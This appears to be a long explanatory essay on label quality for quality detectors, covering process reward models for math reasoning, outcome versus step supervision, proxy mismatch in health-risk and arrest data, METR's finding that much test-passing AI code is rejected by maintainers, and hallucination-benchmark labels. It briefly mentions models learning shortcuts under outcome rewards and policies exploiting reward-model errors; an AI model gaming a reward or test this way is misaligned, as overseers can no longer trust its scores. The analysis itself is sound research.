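The 6.4-point gap on ProcessBench between the detectors trained on the model judge's labels and on the Qwen team's rollouts is the cleanest comparison, because only the labels differed. The detector trained on human labels scored highest, though those labels belong to different solutions, which may explain part of its lead. It did so with less than a third as many examples and despite the known errors in PRM800K. It also did best on harder problems, even though the human annotators had labeled only solutions to problems from the MATH competition set.

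The detector trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels approved almost everything on the hardest problems, which came from the Omni-MATH collection. It recognised 95% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 4% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 7.7. We would expect this pattern from labels that count an incorrect step as good when later steps correct it.

### Why the two tests rank the labels differently

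On best-of-8, the detector trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels did best, and the one trained on human labels did worse than the one trained on the model judge's labels. The differences are small, though, and all four detectors did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

This is partly because many right answers come from flawed reasoning. The team sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, kept those with right answers, and checked the steps by hand. On grade-school problems, 5.1% contained a flawed step. The share rose to 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. Best-of-8 gives full credit for picking one of these solutions, while ProcessBench penalises a detector for approving it. A detector that catches the flaw may instead pick a solution with a wrong answer, which lowers its best-of-8 score.

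The results also depend on how the detector's step scores are combined into a score for the whole solution. If each score is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier steps are right, their product is the chance that the whole solution is right. The Qwen team used the product for the figures in the table. But a detector trained on rollouts predicts at every step the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, and its last prediction already takes the earlier steps into account. A solution with predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95 probably has the right answer, although their product is only 0.29.

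When the Qwen team used only the last step's score, the detector trained on their rollouts rose from 65.9% to 66.7%, just above the majority vote. The human-label detector did best with the lowest step score, which gave 65.6%, while the rollout detector fell to 64.1% under that rule. Each detector therefore worked best when the team used its scores in a way that matched what its labels had measured. When both were used that way, rollout labels were slightly better for choosing answers.

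The team also argues that tuning detectors for best-of-8 makes them score the final answer rather than each step. In four public detectors, including the original *Math-Shepherd* detector (44.5%), the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of the chosen solutions. The figure was only 9.8% for the detector that the Qwen team trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels, so the labels alone can't be the cause.

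### Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on

To fix this, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the rollout labels and the model judge's labels marked the first error at the same step, or if neither marked an error. This left about 40% of the 860,000 examples. Training on them raised the ProcessBench score from 40.1 to 46.3, about the same as training on all of the judge's labels (46.5). At this scale, agreement filtering saved training time but produced no better a detector than using the judge's labels alone, and it required both kinds of label for every example.

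A larger experiment, which filtered 3 million examples down to half that number, went better. With hard labels, the ProcessBench score rose from 40.2 to 66.5, and best-of-8 accuracy rose by nearly two points to 67.2%. With soft labels, the ProcessBench score reached only 49.3. Soft labels probably did worse because they give a good step a value such as 0.4 when the solver often fails to reach the right answer from it, which makes good steps harder to tell from bad ones. Before filtering, the two kinds of label had produced the same score, perhaps because other errors hid the difference.

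The team didn't report results at the larger scale for a detector trained only on the judge's labels, so it is hard to tell how much the rollouts contributed. Indirect evidence suggests they help, since the finished 7-billion-parameter detector scored 73.5, while the much larger model that served as judge scored 61.2 when asked to find the errors itself. However, the detector started from a model specialised in mathematics, which may account for some of its lead.

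Filtering probably leaves out many hard cases, as with the fingerprint labels that several matchers had to agree on. A solver that keeps failing on a hard problem will mark correct steps as wrong, and those steps will be filtered out because a competent judge disagrees with the labels.

### Correcting for the strength of the solver

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to improve rollout labels without a stronger judge. They compared labels from four solvers with the human annotations in ProcessBench. Labels that placed the first error too early came mostly from questions that the solver rarely answered correctly. For the more capable Qwen solver, labels that placed the error too late came mostly from questions that the solver usually answered correctly, which is consistent with it repairing mistakes. Late labels were usually close to the true error.

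Their correction divides the success rate after a step by the solver's success rate on the whole question:

corrected label = min(ĉ / SC, 1)

Here ĉ is the share of completions that succeed after the step, and SC is the share that succeed when the solver starts from scratch. Suppose a strong solver answers a question correctly 80% of the time from scratch and 40% of the time after a certain step, while a weak solver does so 20% of the time from scratch and 10% after the step. The step's corrected label is 0.5 with either solver, but its uncorrected label is 0.4 with the strong solver and 0.1 with the weak one.

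Division can't fix the label of a correct step when all eight completions from it fail, because the result is still zero. Ding and colleagues therefore left out questions that the solver rarely answered correctly. They also used the corrected soft labels only near the first apparent error, starting two steps before it, and used hard labels for earlier steps.

On ProcessBench, these measures cut the share of mislabeled solutions from 56.2% to 19.1% for one solver and from 51.8% to 29.4% for another. Much of this reduction may come from leaving out the difficult questions. A detector trained on 197,000 examples then scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the one trained on human labels.

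Ding and colleagues describe this as an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of the untrained model acting as a judge. Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of the correction. They combined rollout labels with those of a stronger judge and trained on 100,000 examples, scoring 60.8 with the corrections and 52.5 without them.

The 59.1 detector was also weak on hard problems, and its overall advantage over the human-label detector came entirely from easier ones. On OlympiadBench, it located more of the errors (44.2% against 35.7%) but recognised only 47.8% of sound solutions, compared with 87.3% for the human-label detector. Anyone using it would therefore get false alarms on about half of the correct solutions.

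The method also treats every step of a solution with a right answer as correct, provided the solver usually gets the question right. Any flawed steps in these solutions therefore enter the training data as good ones. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that rollouts can't detect such steps.

### Discounting mistakes that the solver repairs

Xie and colleagues dealt with self-repair more directly, using a small language model to check whether the later text of every successful completion explicitly corrects the step in question. If it does, the success no longer counts as evidence that the step was correct. This raised the ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3.

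When a step is right but the solver fails to reach the correct answer from it, the step's label is harder to correct in this way, because the failed completions contain no sign that the step was right. Xie and colleagues instead used the detector to revise its own training labels. After a first round of training, they replaced each label that differed strongly from the detector's score with that score, then trained again. Three rounds of this raised the ProcessBench score to 57.4.

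One of their examples is a solution that factorises 10,101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A detector trained on ordinary rollout labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100. Discounting repairs lowered the score to 42.6, and relabelling lowered it to 35.8.

The judge checks only for explicit corrections, so it will miss a solver that continues with the right number without mentioning the error. Relabelling assumes that when the detector and a label disagree strongly, the detector is more likely to be right. If the detector has learned a systematic error in the labels, the two will agree and relabelling won't correct it.

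All three remedies improved error-finding much more than answer selection. Although the tests and the models writing the answers differed, the best detector of similar size from each project only slightly outperformed a majority vote among eight answers, which needs no training. The gains were 1.4 points for the Qwen team, 1.4 points for Ding and colleagues, and 0.1 points for Xie and colleagues.

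### The case that final outcomes are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that process supervision has no large statistical advantage over outcome supervision. In their model, each step of a task earns a reward, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. The learner sees many complete attempts, but only the total reward for each. It then fits a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the predicted totals match the observed ones as closely as possible.

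They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rewards predict the average outcome of any policy π with an error of at most roughly

H<sup>3/2</sup> × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts in the data and M the number of reward functions under consideration. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often π takes some step in some situation and how often the data contain it. If π does something ten times as often as the data-collecting policy did, C is at least 10.

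To keep the error fixed, n has to grow with H<sup>3</sup>, so doubling the number of steps takes about eight times as many attempts. That is a substantial increase, but far from the exponential growth researchers had feared. Learning from step rewards requires similar coverage, so outcome supervision is no harder "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps.

The result is surprising because errors in the rewards for single steps can cancel when the rewards are added up. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same situation. Suppose openings A and B lead to the same position, from which endings C and D are possible, and the data include all four combinations. If the learned reward for A is 0.2 too high and the reward for C is 0.2 too low, the total for A followed by C is right. For the totals of the other combinations to be right as well, D must also be 0.2 too low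 and B must be 0.2 too high. The errors can cancel everywhere only if all openings are wrong by the same amount and all endings by the opposite amount, and such errors don't affect which route looks best.

All four step rewards in this example are still wrong. The theorem limits the error in a policy's average outcome but doesn't guarantee that the reward for any particular step is accurate, so it doesn't conflict with the Qwen team's results. A policy trained only on outcomes may learn to reach right answers while a detector trained on outcomes remains poor at finding wrong steps. If a flawed step leads to a right answer, step rewards that add up to the outcome need not penalise it.

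The theorem also has demanding conditions. The true reward function must be among the learner's candidates, the totals must be free of recording errors, and the data must come from one fixed policy. The data must also cover every policy that training might produce, though a more cautious version of the method needs coverage only for the best one.

Coverage is a particular problem for language models. If the situation is all the text so far, two different openings never lead to the same situation, and the argument about shared positions no longer applies. Jia and colleagues note, when discussing a related method, that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole solutions. If a policy is twice as likely as the data-collecting model to make its preferred choice at each of 20 steps, it is 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times as likely to write that whole solution, and C is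 at least that large. The guarantee is useful only if different texts can count as the same situation, for example because they have reached the same equation.

### Using rollout labels as step rewards

A soft rollout label estimates the solver's chance of success after a step, which reinforcement-learning researchers call a Q-value. Adding up these chances as rewards can favour the wrong policy. Jia and colleagues also prove that in some tasks the policy that maximises the sum falls at least 1/3 below the best possible outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1.

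A hypothetical two-step task shows why. The solver always starts with step A, after which it succeeds 60% of the time whatever it does next. If it started with step B instead, it would succeed only 10% of the time, because it usually continues badly, but one particular continuation always works. The Q-values add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 along the A route and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 along the best B route. A policy that maximises the sum would therefore choose A, even though the best B route always succeeds.

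The remedy is to reward each step by how much it changes the chance of success, which is the original meaning of "advantage" in reinforcement learning. The solver's chance at the start is 0.6, so the rewards total 0 + 0 = 0 on the A route and −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 on the B route. B's total is now higher by exactly the difference in true success rates. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding steps by their advantage under any solver, even a poor one, leads to the best policy if the estimates are accurate enough and coverage is adequate.

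Advantages still measure success, so a wrong step that the solver always fixes has an advantage of zero, the same as a correct step that doesn't change the chance of success. This theorem doesn't address the separate problem of how policies exploit errors in a process reward model.

### When outcome training teaches a detector to check steps

Outcome labels can improve step checking without being used to produce step labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to reason in writing about a solution, mark each step as valid or invalid, and predict whether the whole solution is correct. The reward was 1 if this prediction matched the outcome label and 0 otherwise. Training used this reward to reinforce or discourage everything the model had written, including its step labels.

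Training on only 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 60.3 to 85.2. Two earlier methods for learning step scores from outcomes reached 41.5 and 45.3 using a closely related model and 197,000 solutions. The trained Qwen model also beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored about 79 when Fan and colleagues prompted them to judge the steps.

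The idea is that if careful step checking helps a model predict the outcome, rewarding good predictions will reinforce careful checking. Fan and colleagues derive a lower limit on how much information about the steps the written reasoning must contain:

information about steps ≥ H(D | R) − H<sub>b</sub>(P<sub>e</sub>) − H(D | Y, R)

H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome after the model has read the solution but before it writes any reasoning. P<sub>e</sub> is the model's final error rate, and H<sub>b</sub> converts that rate into bits. H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty that would remain if the model also knew which steps were correct.

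Suppose the outcome starts as a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the model's final predictions are wrong 10% of the time, which leaves at most 0.47 bits. If knowing the correct steps would leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits about the steps. If it would leave 0.6 bits, the lower bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Even a positive bound doesn't ensure that the step labels written after the reasoning are right, because it applies only to the information in the reasoning.

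The experiments mostly fit these conditions. Training raised the model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning before giving labels, but by only 0.7 points when it gave labels without reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its step checking peaked early and then got worse, apparently because it had learned a shortcut. A version of the same model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both tasks and kept its gains.

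Gains were smaller on tasks where an AI agent uses tools over several turns. Average accuracy at finding the first bad action rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points for the three models tested. An agent can fail because it never looked something up. In such cases no single action is clearly wrong, so the outcome is little help in judging the steps.

Before this training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking could find errors better than the Qwen team's detector trained on human labels. Outcome rewards probably strengthened an ability the model already had, which would explain why 3,200 examples were enough. A model without that ability might learn only the shortcut.

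### When predicted success is the right target

A program that searches for an answer often builds more partial solutions than it has the computing power to continue, so it should continue the ones most likely to succeed. A soft rollout label estimates that likelihood, which makes it a better guide here than a perfect judge of correctness. The judge would reject a partial solution with an error that the solver would almost certainly correct, and approve a flawless one that the solver can't finish.

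As with labels from a single fingerprint matcher, this holds only if the same solver, or a very similar one, will finish the work. The labels also go out of date when training improves the solver, because its chance of success changes while the correctness of the step doesn't. A team that uses rollout labels during training therefore has to keep making new ones.

The predicted chance of a correct final answer is the wrong target when people will use the reasoning itself. The reader of a proof needs every line to be correct, and an engineer may reuse an intermediate result in another calculation where nobody will correct it if it is wrong. A student using a tutoring program may most need an explanation of an error that a strong solver would correct without comment.

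## Accurate labels for the wrong quantity

A rollout label can give a solver's chance of success exactly and still mislead someone who needs every step to be correct. Any outcome label can have this problem, because a checker can record the outcome correctly even when the outcome isn't quite what people wanted to know.

For a single item, let T be its value on the target, O the true outcome, and L the label that the checker recorded. The total error in the label has two parts:

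L − T = (L − O) + (O − T)

L − O is label noise, and O − T is proxy mismatch.

### Why more data and better checkers don't remove it

More training data moves a detector's scores towards the average label L for each kind of item, and a better checker moves L towards the task outcome O. Even with unlimited data and a perfect checker, if the average of O for some kind of item differs from the average of T, the quality the detector is meant to measure, its scores for those items will be wrong by that difference.

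The first step describes an ideal detector. A real one is less exact and can end up closer to the target by luck or because its developers withheld some of the information. The second step is true by definition, since a checker that recorded something closer to T would be measuring a different outcome. The third step is a factual claim about each case, and most disagreements are about it.

Some mismatch is harmless. A sick patient may have low medical bills one year by chance, and such differences average out over many patients. If bills understated every patient's needs by the same amount, the ranking of patients would still be right. Mismatch does harm when the gap between bills and needs varies with something that is in the detector's inputs or correlates with them.

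Suppose two groups of patients both need care worth 5 units on average, but one receives 5 and the other 4. Within each group, the amount received has a standard deviation of 2. With 100 records from each group, the standard error of each group's average is 0.2, and with 10,000 records it is 0.02. More records therefore tend to bring the estimate for the second group closer to 4, although its average need is 5.

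### Telling mismatch from noise

Repeating the measurement is a simple way to distinguish random errors from mismatch, because averaging several runs shrinks only the random errors. Checking a patient's medical bills twice would correct typing errors, but it wouldn't reveal treatment the patient needed and never got.

Some label noise also survives repetition, as when no test exercises a bug. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends a thought experiment that helps with these cases. The Oracle Test is to imagine that a model could predict the outcome perfectly and consider what concerns would remain. If someone knew for certain whether a code change did what the issue required, they would no longer worry about missed bugs but would still worry about unreadable code.

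Social scientists have dealt with this problem for much longer, because they often study things they can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach apply social science terms to computer systems. The thing being studied is a construct, and the measurable stand-in is its operationalisation. Reliability is how stable the measurements are when repeated, and construct validity is how well they capture the construct. Guerdan and colleagues compare poor reliability to statistical variance and poor validity to statistical bias.

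*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several components of validity in its discussion of language models as judges. Content validity means that a measure covers every relevant aspect of the construct. A test suite lacks it if the construct includes readable code, because tests don't check readability. Convergent validity means that the measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity means that it does not also measure something else, such as the length of an answer.

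Accuracy on held-out data, the usual test of a detector, can't show that the detector measures quality, because the held-out labels come from the same source as the training labels and contain the same mismatch.

### Health costs and health needs

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are limited, so health systems use commercial software to predict who needs help most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such product at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

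The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A developer who compared scores with costs would have found little sign of bias.

However, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores and had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

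The reason was that equally sick patients did not cost the same. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poverty can still make it harder to get to a doctor or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination and lower trust in the health system. The claims recorded spending accurately, so almost all of the problem was proxy mismatch. The same label would have worked well for an insurer that only wanted to forecast its spending.

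To show the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no detector could know in advance, so 46.5% isn't a forecast of what a better label would achieve.

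Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so they already had more than a proportional share of places. Comparing the health of patients with the same score reveals the problem, which those shares alone would not show.

### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new predictors on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each predictor ranked highest.

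| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last, but the predictors differed much less in how well they found costly or sick patients. Guerdan and colleagues recommend that developers train on one outcome and test the result on several others. A team that ran this check here but looked only at overall performance might have judged all three labels acceptable.

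The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training method. The new label may itself have been based partly on chronic conditions, so the improvement on other measures of health could be smaller.

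*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) later reached a similar result with a different measure. A statistical difference between Black and White patients in the high-risk group disappeared when predicted chronic conditions replaced predicted cost as the label, but differences remained among lower-risk patients.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the original scores. Doctors reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random from those with the same scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

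### When extra information makes a detector worse

Developers usually give a detector every feature that improves its predictions of the label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when the label differs from the quantity of interest, adding such a feature can make predictions of that quantity worse.

Arrest records can be accurate labels for the wrong quantity. Courts want to know whether a person will commit another crime, but the available records show only whether police arrested the person again. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested for any new one. Adding neighbourhood to a model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime.

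The theorem compares two ideal predictors of the outcome. One uses only the features X, and the other also uses Z. Measuring each predictor's average squared error against the target gives

error with Z − error without Z ≥ −2 × average Cov(prediction with Z, target | X)

The covariance measures whether the fuller prediction and the target move together among items with the same X. If they move in opposite directions, the right-hand side is positive, and adding Z makes the predictor worse. For a single feature with a linear effect, this happens when its correlations with the outcome and the target have opposite signs after accounting for the other features.

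Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea by comparing two models that predicted future costs on a synthetic version of the health data. One used 128 measures of current health, while the other added past spending and demographic details, for a total of 150 features. The smaller model found more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, regardless of how many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients.

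They also proved that if the outcome differs from the target only by independent random noise, extra information generally helps. Developers have difficulty knowing which situation applies, because they usually can't observe how a feature relates to the target. In their test on 25,918 felony cases, the researchers had to simulate the crimes, and which model was better depended on what they assumed about neighbourhoods.

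Fitting the outcome label more closely for each group doesn't fix a mismatch between the label and the target either. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) calls a label biased if, even with the best possible predictor of that label fitted to each group, people with the same score have different average target values depending on their group. Testing the predictor against the same label won't reveal this bias.

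### Maintainers and test-passing code

The METR study of AI-written code changes involves both label noise and mismatch, so its figures need more careful interpretation. METR used attempts by five models at 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that had been merged.

To adjust for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% rate for human changes. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted rate would be 34/68, or 50%. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that a little over half of attempts passed the tests and that the adjusted acceptance rate was about a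 third.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers judge good AI changes as harshly as good human ones. It also counts every rejection of a human change as inconsistency, although some rejections could be due to standards that have risen since the original merge.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and the reasons correspond to different failures of the label:

| Reason for rejection | Type of failure, if the outcome is "does what the issue asks without breaking anything" |
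|---|---|
| The change doesn't fix the issue or has bugs | Label noise |
| The change breaks other code | Label noise |
| The code is verbose or ignores the project's standards | Proxy mismatch |

METR documented no reason for a few rejections, which could belong in either category. The Decoder's article *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises that many rejections were for basic functional errors, so the 24-point gap is too large an estimate of mismatch.

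The balance between test failures and quality problems also varied by model. Claude 4 Opus had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious because the code passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. A test score alone can't be used to distinguish these kinds of progress.

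METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human changes, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI changes. The study covers only three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

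METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. A small check supported this assumption, as only one of 27 issues had a valid fix among the failed changes. OpenAI's later audit of the same benchmark found many more tests that reject valid fixes, though it looked at tasks that OpenAI's model often failed. If METR missed some valid fixes, the true gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is smaller than it estimated.

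The test score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rate. This evidence is weak because the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

### Supported by the reference, or true

Hallucination detectors are quality detectors that try to identify answers in which a language model states something false or made up. To test one, researchers usually take questions with short reference answers, have a model answer them, and label each answer by comparing it with the reference. Researchers mostly use these labels to evaluate detectors, but labels for training would have the same problem.

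Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, point out that this comparison can measure two different things. Let R be the reference and c any claim in the answer. The two definitions of a hallucination are:

- **Unsupported:** the answer contains some claim c that R does not establish.
- **False:** the answer contains some claim c that R contradicts, or a specific claim c that is untrue.

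A reference can fail to establish a claim without contradicting it. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference is "Canberra".

| Answer | Unsupported? | False? |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | No | No |
| Canberra, where parliament moved in 1927 | Yes | No |
| Canberra, where parliament moved in 1950 | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Yes | Yes |

The definitions disagree only about the second answer, which adds a true detail. Language models often add such details, so this case can account for many labels.

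To measure the effect, the researchers collected three small models' answers to 300 questions. One person labelled all 900 answers as true or false, consulting outside sources where necessary. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed closely with the first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Language-model judges then labelled the same answers using instructions based on each definition. The table shows the judges' errors, measured against the human labels.

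| Judge | Instruction | True answers rejected | False answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Is it supported? | 76% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Is it true? | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | Is it supported? | 51% | 4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Is it true? | 12% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Is it supported? | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Is it true? | 11% | 14% |

When GPT-5.4 was asked about support, it rejected 144 of the 147 true answers from one of the models. Running it again would probably have produced much the same labels, because it was consistently applying a rule that didn't match the target. A second judge with the same instruction might have agreed with it, making the labels look reliable.

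Two further experiments suggest that the definition caused most of these errors. Valjakka and colleagues varied the length and structure of the instructions separately from the definition, and only the definition made a detectable difference. When they removed the extra details from a set of answers and asked about support again, the share of true answers rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

More capable judges didn't reliably make fewer of these errors. GPT-5.4 made more than GPT-5-mini, while Claude Opus 4.7 made few under either instruction. Changing the instruction didn't help every judge either, as the small model Llama-3-8B accepted many more false answers when asked about truth.

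"Supported" is still a reasonable definition for some tasks. When a model summarises a document, people usually want every claim to come from that document, so an unsupported detail is a fault even if it is true.

### Word overlap and answer length

Many researchers have labelled answers with an even simpler rule, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer and its reference share in the same order. A common practice is to label any answer with a score below 0.3 a hallucination. If the answer contains the whole reference, the score is

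ROUGE-L = 2r / (n + r)

where r is the number of words in the reference and n the number in the answer. With a two-word reference, an answer that contains both words scores 0.31 if it is 11 words long and 0.29 if it is 12. A correct answer can therefore become a "hallucination" by being one word longer.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared detectors' results under these labels and under labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer was correct. The metric was AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

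The largest drop was for a detector based on perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's words were according to the model that wrote it. On a Mistral model's answers to real Google searches, its score fell from 0.852 with overlap labels to 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides the difference by the lower score, and dividing by the original score gives 31%. Guessing scores 0.5, so the detector lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

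Results averaged over three sets of questions are more mixed. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, and Eigenscore compares the model's internal representations of those answers.

| Detector | Llama answers: overlap labels | Llama answers: judge's labels | Mistral answers: overlap labels | Mistral answers: judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
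| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Overlap labels made all three detectors look better on Mistral's answers, but on Llama's answers they made only Eigenscore look better. The choice of label also changed which detector ranked first, from Eigenscore under overlap labels to semantic entropy under the judge's labels.

Length probably explains much of the inflation. Eigenscore had a correlation of 0.83 with answer length for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it would do well with any label that penalises long answers. In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding new claims. With enough repetition, the AUROC under overlap labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

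Length also helped predict correctness, because incorrect answers tended to be longer. When the models saw five example answers first, the average length of several responses scored 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral under the judge's labels. Semantic entropy scored 0.773 and 0.732, and Eigenscore 0.747 and 0.694. Counting words therefore worked nearly as well as the more sophisticated methods, and better than Eigenscore on Mistral's answers.

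The judge also made mistakes. People checked 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the judge's labels and the overlap labels conflicted. They found that only 74% of the answers the judge had labeled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 40% for the overlap labels. The sample makes both methods look worse than they would on ordinary answers, but the judge clearly agreed more with people.

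### Outcomes that nobody sees

Every item so far has had an outcome, but in many decisions an outcome exists only if someone chose to act. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring them, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

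A detector trained on such records learns the wrong probability. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes it as learning P(Y | X, D = 1) when people want P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome, X is the recorded information, and D = 1 means that a person chose to act.

Suppose 100 loan applicants look identical in a bank's database. Twenty of them have a letter from an employer, which the loan officer reads but doesn't record. Of those 20, 5% would default; of the other 80, 40% would. The officer lends only to the 20 with letters, so the recorded default rate is 5%. If the bank replaces the officer with a detector trained on these records and lends to every applicant who looks the same in the database, 33% will default. Every label in the records is correct, and another decade of loans by the same officer wouldn't reveal the problem.

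Courts face a similar problem with bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that when a judge's decision leads to detention before trial, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have returned to court or committed another crime, the outcomes that risk scores are supposed to predict. These missing outcomes affect evaluation as well as training because, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the available data come from the decision system that people hope to improve.

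Decisions can also change the outcomes people observe. If a programme gives a very sick patient extra care and the patient recovers, the record shows a good outcome. A detector trained on such records could predict that similar patients need little help.

Researchers have found partial remedies. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* uses the experts' decision as the label where they agree very consistently, and the observed outcome elsewhere. This works only if the experts are right when they agree. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences in strictness among decision-makers. If chance largely determines who handles a case, lenient decision-makers reveal outcomes that strict ones would have hidden, but the outcomes of cases that everyone would reject remain unknown.

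Even with such methods, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may only narrow a detector's performance to a range when decision-makers see information missing from the records. Getting a single figure requires two strong assumptions: among cases with the same records, the decision to act must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of selection. The loan officer's letters violate the first assumption.

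A checker that runs on every item, such as a test suite, can grade all attempts at a task, including those that no maintainer would merge. A detector trained on whether merged changes later caused trouble would have no labels for the changes that maintainers rejected. Labels from real use may be closer to the target than test results, but they are more likely to be missing for the worst items.

### When people disagree about the target

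One objection is that the target may not be well defined, in which case it may seem meaningless to say that a label measures the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health has many dimensions and no single, precise measure, and maintainers disagree about what code is good enough to merge.

Showing that a label measures the wrong quantity doesn't always require an exact definition of the right one, though. At equal risk scores, Black patients had more chronic conditions than other patients and were sicker by several separate measures of illness severity. Someone could dispute any one of these measures and still accept that the scores understated Black patients' needs. METR also tried a looser definition of success, counting a change if it passed the tests and a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready to merge. Adjusted scores were still roughly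 half the test scores. When every reasonable version of the target differs from the label in the same direction, the mismatch is real even if its size is uncertain.

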